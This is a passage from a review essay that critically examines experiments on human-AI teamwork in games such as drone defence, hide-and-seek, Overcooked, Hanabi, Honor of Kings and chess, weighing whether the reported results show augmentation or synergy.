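| None | 74.2% | 9.8 |
| 500 human demonstrations | 83.8% | 2.2 |
| 500 games by a trained agent | 86.2% | 9.0 |
| 500 corrected games | 95.3% | 3.5 |

The first row may be wrong, because the thesis lists the same average and standard deviation for the unaided agent in the simpler scenario, although the text puts the agent's success rate there at about 90%. The gain from corrections over no help is therefore uncertain, at 21 percentage points according to the table and 10 according to the text.

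The ranking of the methods is more certain. All five runs with corrections finished above every run with human demonstrations and every unaided run. Full human demonstrations sped up learning but did not significantly raise the final success rate (p = 0.67), and demonstrations from a trained agent worked about as well. The 2023 paper had reported a significant benefit from human demonstrations, but it apparently treated successive scores from the same training run as independent. The thesis compares whole runs, which is sounder.

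The third and fourth rows give the best evidence that people contributed something. Trained agents generated both sets of games, and people intervened in only one. The interventions added about 9 percentage points (p = 0.04). But all five runs seem to have used the same 500 corrected games, so they show how much results vary by chance in training, not how much they would vary with different people.

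People corrected an agent that was already trained, and the researchers then used the recordings to train a new one from scratch. The new agent needed fewer training games, but that saving leaves out the games used to train the first. Anyone starting without an agent would have to train both, which could easily take more games than training one agent unaided. The main benefit is that the second agent ends up better.

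### Why corrections might teach more

Islam and colleagues think corrections worked best because they covered more varied situations. In a comparison of 500 winning games of each kind, the corrected games covered 4,116 more distinct positions than the trained agent's games and 2,761 more than the human demonstrations. Visits were also spread more evenly in the corrected games. Entropy, a measure of that spread, was more than 10% higher according to the paper and more than 20% higher according to the thesis. The people's and the agent's paths overlapped little, while the corrected games included areas that both had used.

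This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers matched the number of games but not their length, and longer games visit more positions. Another of their results is weak evidence against it. In the simpler scenario, they trained one agent on 2,500 games played by a trained agent, and another on 2,000 such games plus 500 human demonstrations. The mixture should have been more varied, but its advantage (96% to 91%) was not statistically significant. With five runs each, though, the test could have missed a real difference.

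Another possible explanation is that Islam and colleagues kept only games that the defenders won. Suppose an agent wins 80 of 100 games by itself, and a person rescues 10 of the other 20. Recordings of the agent alone would contain only situations that it already handles well. The corrected set would add 10 games that the agent would have lost, which show how to deal with its weaknesses. Researchers could test this explanation by replaying each starting position without the person to find the rescued games, then training one agent on those games and another on an equal number that needed no rescue.

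### Whether the live team beat both

Islam and colleagues conclude that human-AI collaboration "outperforms human-controlled and fully autonomous AI agents". To support this, they would need the win rate of people and drones playing together, which is not in the paper, its appendices, the workshop paper or the thesis. The 95.3% is the score of drones flying without supervision. It shows that people helped produce a better agent, and it raises the score that a live team would have to beat.

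The paper's other evidence is a user study. Eleven people first controlled all five drones for 30 to 40 games, then corrected a trained agent for another 30 to 40. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when correcting, and rated their own performance higher. The performance rating came from a workload questionnaire item that asked how successful they thought they had been compared with the previous round, so it does not measure how often they won.

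Participants had several reasons to feel more successful in the second round. They had already practised for at least half an hour and, according to the workshop paper, needed time to get used to the interface. The trained agent would also have won most games even if they had never touched the controls. Only 11 of the 30 people who had agreed to take part finished, so people who disliked the task may be missing from the results.

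The researchers could have measured the missing win rate in the second round. Eleven people playing 30 to 40 games each gives 330 to 440 games, enough to measure a win rate near 80% to within about 4 points either way, before allowing for differences between people. If the researchers still have the losing games, they could calculate the rate now and compare it with the same agent's win rate when playing alone from the same starting positions. The paper also describes 500 winning demonstrations from 11 people, but at a 64% win rate, a first round of that size would produce at most about 280. The participants may have played more than the described rounds, or the total may include earlier games.

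The score for people alone is also a weak baseline. One person had to steer five drones by clicking points on a map, and about 80% of the participants had no experience of drone control or defence. A trained operator, or five people with one drone each, might have won far more than 64%.

### How much advice to give

Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a related drone game to study the amount of advice. Leaving out a term that discourages large outputs, the loss for their agent's policy is

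L = −βQ(s, g(s)) + (1 − β)‖g(s) − u‖²,

where g(s) is the action the agent would choose, u is the recorded action, and β is between 0 and 1. When β is 1, the agent looks only for actions with a high estimated value. When β is 0, it only copies, and has no way to discover that its teacher was wrong.

Agents that received advice 10% of the time learned faster and did better than agents without it. Raising the share to 20% improved results further and made them more consistent. Agents advised 100% of the time did poorly in test games, which the researchers attribute to a lack of independent exploration. Islam and colleagues found no significant difference between batches with 30%, 50% and 70% demonstrations, but even at 70% their agent learned partly from its own games.

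The "experts" giving advice in this training were a hand-written algorithm and a trained agent, not people. The researchers plan to replace them with people later. The amount of advice needed may then differ, because people can be inconsistent and their time is expensive.

In one test, three intruders attacked five defenders, and the two intruders nearest the zone were decoys. The trained drones fell for the decoys when flying alone but succeeded with a human operator's help. This is the closest the drone research comes to a live-team result, but the researchers show only one game with the operator and one without, and they give no win rate. The drones may have failed alone because a fixed rule sent each defender after its closest enemy, which made them easy to decoy. A better rule for assigning targets might have worked without the operator.

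### One person guiding a whole team

Demonstrating teamwork normally takes one person per player. *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a single expert in a hide-and-seek game, where seekers must catch every hider within two minutes. The hiders move at 8 metres per second and the seekers at only 5, so seekers do much better if they block escape routes together. The expert switched between the seekers, clicking where the selected one should go while a simple script made the others chase the nearest hider. The expert spent 40 minutes on this in total, compared with the five and a half hours or more that the 11 people spent correcting drones.

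The researchers first trained a network on thousands of games between scripted players, then adjusted it using the expert's games. With three seekers against three hiders, their best policy succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 36.4% for scripted seekers.

Much of that improvement may have had nothing to do with the expert. The researchers' results with four players on each side show why:

| Seekers' training | Success rate |
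|---|---|
| None (scripted seekers) | 48.7% |
| Scripted games only, predicting a seeker's position five steps ahead | 81.3% |
| The same, then adjusted using the expert's games | 80.7% |
| Scripted games, predicting the whole team's moves, then adjusted using the expert's games | 94.2% |

Looking further ahead added over 30 percentage points without any human guidance, and adding the expert's games then brought no further gain. The expert's games helped only a network that had learned to predict its teammates' actions. That 13-point gain may have come partly from the change of network, because the new network was not tested without the expert's games.

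A separate test gives better evidence that the guidance mattered. With one scripted and one trained seeker against two hiders, Ji and colleagues report improvements of 29.2%, 46.7% and 59.8% after 10, 20 and 40 minutes of guidance. These must be relative gains, since the pair's final success rate was only 56.4%. They imply that the success rate rose from about 35% to 46%, 52% and then 56%. The first increase may be partly due to the change of network, but the later ones suggest that more guidance helped, with diminishing returns.

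The method also worked on small wheeled robots, though less clearly. Three trained seekers succeeded in 16 of 20 games against three hiders, while scripted seekers succeeded in 11 of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. The hiders always followed a script, so the seekers may have learned tricks that would fail against people or against hiders that learn. As in the drone study, the researchers recorded people and agents playing together but did not report how often those teams won. They also did not test a person controlling all the seekers, so the experiment cannot show augmentation or synergy.

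### Deciding which agent deserves the feedback

Feedback on a team's result doesn't show which agents were responsible for it. Suppose a person watches two drone games and prefers the one in which the defenders won. In that game, four drones closed in on the intruder while the fifth flew the wrong way. A single judgement about the game encourages the behaviour of all five. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) addresses this by using preferences about individual agents. This is more work for the person, who might have to make five judgements per comparison instead of one.

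Most methods simply treat human feedback as data for training a policy, according to *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The paper instead proposes modelling how the agents' decisions affect one another, then choosing the intervention with the largest predicted effect on the desired outcome. This could save human effort when one agent's behaviour determines what the others can do, but only if the model is accurate.

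Corrections avoid part of the problem, because an operator who takes over a drone shows a better action for that drone at that moment. But the action may be better only while the other drones keep behaving as they did. Suppose an operator sends one drone to cover a gap that another has left. If the second drone later learns to stay in place, the first will still fly over to cover a gap that no longer exists. When several agents learn at once, people may therefore need to correct them again after each round of training.

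## Training agents and people to fit each other

Agents trained only by playing with copies of themselves, known as self-play, can settle on habits that work badly with other partners. For example, two players who meet in a narrow corridor can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained by self-play will settle on one side, more or less by chance, and will then never collide with its copy, but it will collide every time with a person who keeps to the other side. If a game has five such two-way choices, a partner who picks at random will match the agent on all five only once in 32 times.

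Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned a private code in the card game Hanabi. The agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a teammate's newest card was safe to play, a meaning no person would immediately understand. Private codes do no harm in a game like Go, where the agent has no partner.

Researchers have often studied the problem in Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked. Both are purely cooperative, so a high score shows that two players work well together but not that they would beat an opponent.

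### Practising with an imitation of a person

In Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a program that imitates people, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with that imitator as its partner. They trained a second imitator on the other half to stand in for people in the tests.

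Self-play agents scored far less with the stand-in than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match even a program that imitated people. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, they used only one, and would wait beside it for their partner to collect the soup while the partner was filling the other. The agent that had practised with such a program used both pots and scored more.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. One agent had trained through self-play, one within a group of agents, and one with the imitator. Teams with the imitator-trained agent scored significantly more on average than teams with either of the others. They scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the next-best team in the remaining two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted. In a cramped kitchen, for instance, they learned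 to stay out of the route that a self-play agent always took.

Training an agent with an imitation of a human partner works only as well as the imitation matches real people. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration, rather than an experiment, in which a person played with one of Carroll and colleagues' published agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. When the person passed ingredients across the central counter instead of carrying them round, the agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person copied the agent's strategy, the team scored 40. The demonstration shows how an agent can fail when its partner uses an unfamiliar strategy.

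In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with the imitator-trained agent than with another person. This is the two-player equivalent of augmentation, but there was little sign of synergy. In simulation, two self-play agents generally scored more together than the stand-in did, even with a partner trained specifically for it. The exception was one side of the two-pot kitchen, where the stand-in filled a role that the agents had apparently learned badly, so a better agent might remove that advantage.

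### Good scores and good ratings in Hanabi

A Hanabi team can score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, an agent that won a Hanabi competition at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Cyclone rates each possible move by a weighted sum of 12 factors, such as the chance that a card is playable. Suppose playing a playable card is worth 1, playing an unplayable one −1 and making a safe discard 0.1. Playing a card that is 80% likely to be playable is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent plays it instead of discarding.

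Kantack first searched for the weights that best matched 376 of Kantack's own decisions. The best set agreed with 64% of them and served as a clone. Kantack then searched for the weights that scored highest when playing with the clone. The resulting agent discards more readily than the clone, so its partner has to discard less, and it avoids hints that single out unplayable cards. It also relies less on its partner's hints than a version trained by self-play, because people more often point to cards that can't be played yet.

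In the competition, 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents. Teams with Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, 4 more than teams with the agent that had previously been people's best partner. Training with a clone may not explain the whole lead, because Kantack had also built common human hinting habits into the 12 factors. A fairer comparison would have had the same people play with the self-play version of Cyclone.

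Kantack suggests that Cyclone may even be a better partner than a person, based on an earlier test with only two people. In that test, human pairs averaged 17 points, pairs of Cyclones averaged 20.1, and mixed pairs did better than both, which would be synergy. The competition gives little support for this. Its 21 players averaged 16.5 with Cyclone, well below the score of two Cyclones and slightly below the average of 17 that Kantack cites for human pairs on a Hanabi website. If Kantack was one of the two people in the earlier test, Cyclone had been trained specifically to play with Kantack.

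People may also dislike an agent that helps them score well. A 2021 experiment had suggested this, and *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed it up with some of the same researchers. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two agents, from a set of eight, and rated their teamwork. Players earned a dollar for each point of their average score. Without the data from an agent that moved at random, the correlation between score and rating was only 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

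The two agents that scored best with unfamiliar agents received low ratings from people. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that starts from what hints literally reveal about the cards instead of from private codes. Their high ratings fit the explanation of why self-play partners fail.

Obvious mistakes seem to have annoyed players. Players could press a button to flag a questionable move, and when they flagged a card an agent had played, 43% of the time it was one the agent should have known was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that ratings fall by 9 points out of 35 for each extra percentage point of moves in which an agent discards a card it should know is playable. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of moves, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. With only eight agents, the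 study can't reliably rank the features that people like. It measured how much people liked the agents, and without human pairs for comparison, it can't show augmentation or synergy.

### Teaching an agent social norms

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents explicit rules for fitting in with people. In its game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both approach the same crossing. They can only speed up or slow down. Each starts with 50 points, loses points for changing speed and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision leaves the pedestrian with −150 and the vehicle with −100. The best possible combined score is therefore 150, and a collision gives −250. The players keep separate scores, so their interests partly conflict, but there are no opposing teams.

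The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 crossings by 96 people. In crossings that went well, the order became clear early, one player pressed ahead while the other gave way, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. They wrote these three principles into instructions for language models. The models were too slow to play live, so they trained small networks to imitate one model's decisions and play in its place.

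Another 24 people each played 72 rounds, divided equally between four versions of the agent. With the version based on social norms, the two players' total score was nearly four times as high as with a version that had no such guidance, and 43% higher than the total for human pairs. People's own scores were also highest with this version, averaging 68 points.

Much of the advantage over human pairs may have come from avoiding collisions. The social-norms version scored only 12% more than a version instructed to put safety first, which implies that the safety-first version also beat human pairs by about 28%. The human pairs had little reason to maximise their combined score, since the experiment paid them according to how their individual scores ranked.

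The result is still a gain over human pairs, similar to augmentation. It doesn't establish synergy, because the games between agents used different starting positions and speeds from the games with people.

Copying good human play worked less well than using the explicit principles. Networks trained only on the most successful human crossings did worse than those trained on a wider range. Yang and colleagues think the narrowly trained networks never learned to recover when coordination broke down, which is also a reason to record human corrections instead of perfect demonstrations.

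### Changing style during the game

No single policy will suit every partner, so an agent might do better by working out what kind of partner it has. Ni, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, designed such an agent for Team Space Fortress, a game in which one player baits a fortress into lowering its shield and the other shoots it. The fortress fires back, but there is no opposing team.

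The researchers built nine bait programs and seven shooter programs and tested every pair. One shooter destroyed 8.2 fortresses per game with one bait but only 2.1 with a more defensive one. Another shooter destroyed 5.7 with the defensive bait. During a game, the adaptive agent compares its partner's recent actions with what each stored program would probably have done. It picks the closest match and switches to the policy that did best with that program.

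An agent that always identified the bait correctly and chose the best shooter would average about 7.0 fortresses across the nine baits, only about half a fortress more than the best single shooter, which averages 6.5. The gain could be larger or smaller with people, who may not resemble any of the stored programs. Human pairs averaged 2.6 fortresses in earlier research, while the agent pairs averaged 6.0, so a mixed team could improve greatly on human pairs and still fall short of synergy.

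### Partners in competitive games

Chess teams built by Hamade and colleagues showed that fitting a weak partner can matter more than individual strength. Their partner-aware program was much weaker than Leela, but its team beat Leela's. All the players were programs, so the result isn't evidence of augmentation or synergy for people. A team whose weaker member makes half the moves would also almost certainly lose to Leela playing alone.

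*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* is about helping people win in Honor of Kings and also achieve their own goals. The researchers asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. A high MVP score (the game's rating of individual performance) received more votes than victory. Players also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlight moments and collect more resources.

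The researchers' method, reinforcement learning from human gain, rewards an agent for improving on what the person would otherwise have achieved. It has two stages. An ordinary agent first plays alongside a model of a human player, while a network learns to estimate how well the player will do on these personal goals from each situation. This estimate is the baseline, V_H(s). It is not what a person achieves without agents, because the player already has capable agents as teammates. The gain from an agent's action a in situation s is then

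Δ(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s),

where Q_H(s, a) is the player's expected result after that action. In the second stage, training favours actions that bring the player a larger gain than helpful actions usually do, while still rewarding the agent for winning.

Suppose a player with ordinary teammates can expect 0.4 more highlight moments in the rest of a match, and an agent's escort raises this to 0.7. The agent is rewarded for the gain of 0.3, and would get 0 if it did nothing useful. A simpler method rewards the agent for all of the player's highlights, so the agent would get 0.4 even if it did nothing useful. In simulated games, agents trained by the simpler method followed the player around constantly and won much less often.

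Fifteen players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% then played with both the ordinary and the retrained agents, without knowing which they had. Each player teamed up with four agents against a fixed team.

| | Top 1%, ordinary agents | Top 1%, retrained agents | Top 30%, ordinary agents | Top 30%, retrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
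| Highlight moments | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |

With the retrained agents, the weaker players beat the stronger players' usual results on all three personal measures, but both groups won less often. The percentages fit ten games per player with each kind of agent, and if that is how many they played, either drop could easily be due to chance. However, the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so the loss is probably real but small.

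Players nevertheless preferred the retrained agents and rated the overall experience higher. They also achieved better personal results, but the experiment showed no sign of a stronger team. Some of the personal gains may only have moved credit from one teammate to another. For example, when an agent leaves a monster for the player to defeat, the player collects resources that the agent would have taken. The researchers also simulated a compromise in which the agent helps with personal goals only when the team's position is good enough.

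### Letting players edit the agent

Players can also change the agent themselves if they can read its policy. Paleja and colleagues trained Overcooked agents whose policies were small decision trees. For example, an agent might fetch a dish if a pot is full and an onion if not. Players could change the conditions, the actions and the probability of each action.

Fifty people, in five groups of ten, each played four games in each of two kitchens. The first group edited the agent's tree between games. In the second, the agent retrained itself for five minutes after each game and showed the player its new tree. The third group could read a tree that never changed, and the fourth played with the same agent as the third but could not see the tree. The fifth played with a neural network that had trained with many different partners.

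In the kitchen where cooks could work separately or together, people who edited the tree did better than those who could only read it. Both groups whose agents could change improved significantly over the four games. Reading a tree that never changed had no measurable benefit. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other, no group improved significantly, and teams with the neural network beat all the others.

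Before editing, the tree agent averaged 171 points with its training partner in the more open kitchen, compared with 295 for the neural network. Editing narrowed this gap, and the network's remaining lead over the editors was not statistically significant, although ten people per group is too few to show that the two were equal. People who already knew about decision trees improved more, and players disagreed widely about how easy the editor was to use.

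No human-agent group achieved synergy, because two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408 in the open kitchen, far more than any human-agent group. The experiment also had no human pairs, so it can't show augmentation. Editing might be more useful in a competitive game, where a player could fix a weakness that an opponent had just exploited, but Overcooked has no opponents, so the experiment couldn't test this.

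### Practice and changing roles

People need time to learn a partner's habits, so a short experiment may underestimate what a team can do. Siu and colleagues ignored the first of each player's four games with an agent for this or a similar reason, and the two capture-the-flag testers described earlier needed six hours to beat their opponents consistently. Neither study compared practice schedules, nor did Paleja and colleagues. To find out how much joint practice helps, researchers could randomly assign people to one, five or twenty hours with an agent. Other players should practise alone for the same time, because practice also makes people better without the agent, which raises the score the team has to beat.

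Another skill is knowing which part of the job to take. In the hand-and-brain chess study by Nargund and colleagues, players chose before each move whether to name the piece or move it. Before the game, 13 of the 21 said they would rather name the piece if their partner was weaker or about equal, and 14 said they would rather make the move if their partner was stronger. The players weren't told how strong their partner was. Their own ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, so it was stronger than some of them and weaker than others.

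Players therefore had to judge the program as they played. One tested whether it would detect an obvious threat by letting it name the piece. Others drew doubtful conclusions from a few strange moves, and one became convinced that the program was playing badly on purpose. On average, players rated their trust in it at 3 out of 6.

The study left open whether switching roles itself made players' moves worse. To find out, researchers could let half of the players switch freely and give the others fixed roles.

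### Blaming the wrong adviser

Learning is harder when a player has several agents and sees the result only at the end. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, March 2026) studies this in a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decides how many of their five aircraft will attack the enemy's carrier and how many will defend their own. One AI adviser recommends a number for attack and another recommends a number for defence. The final score depends on the damage to both carriers.

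The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but sending them later and more gradually was associated with higher scores. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, but attack timing mattered less. A player who followed both advisers and lost should therefore usually have checked the defence first.

The analysis covered 26 people who each played six games. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often delayed their attack in the next one, even when they had not changed their overall strategy. They were much less likely to do so after a good game, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that people blamed the wrong adviser. If bad defence advice loses a player four points per game and bad attack advice loses one, a player who fixes only the attack can recover at most one of the five points.

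The evidence for misplaced blame is indirect, because the researchers inferred it from changes in tactics. A player who delayed an attack might have been keeping aircraft in reserve for defence, which would be a response to the right problem. The main analysis of attack timing also included only players who had kept the same overall strategy, so it left out those who had changed their defence. Players who had defended in the way the adviser recommended were among the most likely to change strategy after a bad game. The games also varied in difficulty, which gave players another reason to try something different.

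Every player received delayed feedback, so the study can't show that the delay caused the errors. It also had no games without advisers or without people, so it didn't test for augmentation or synergy. In a follow-up, half of the players, chosen at random, could see the damage from each adviser's recommendation a minute or two after acting on it. If delayed feedback is the problem, those players should correct the defence sooner than the others. Asking all the players which adviser they blamed would also show whether their changes in tactics reflect blame.
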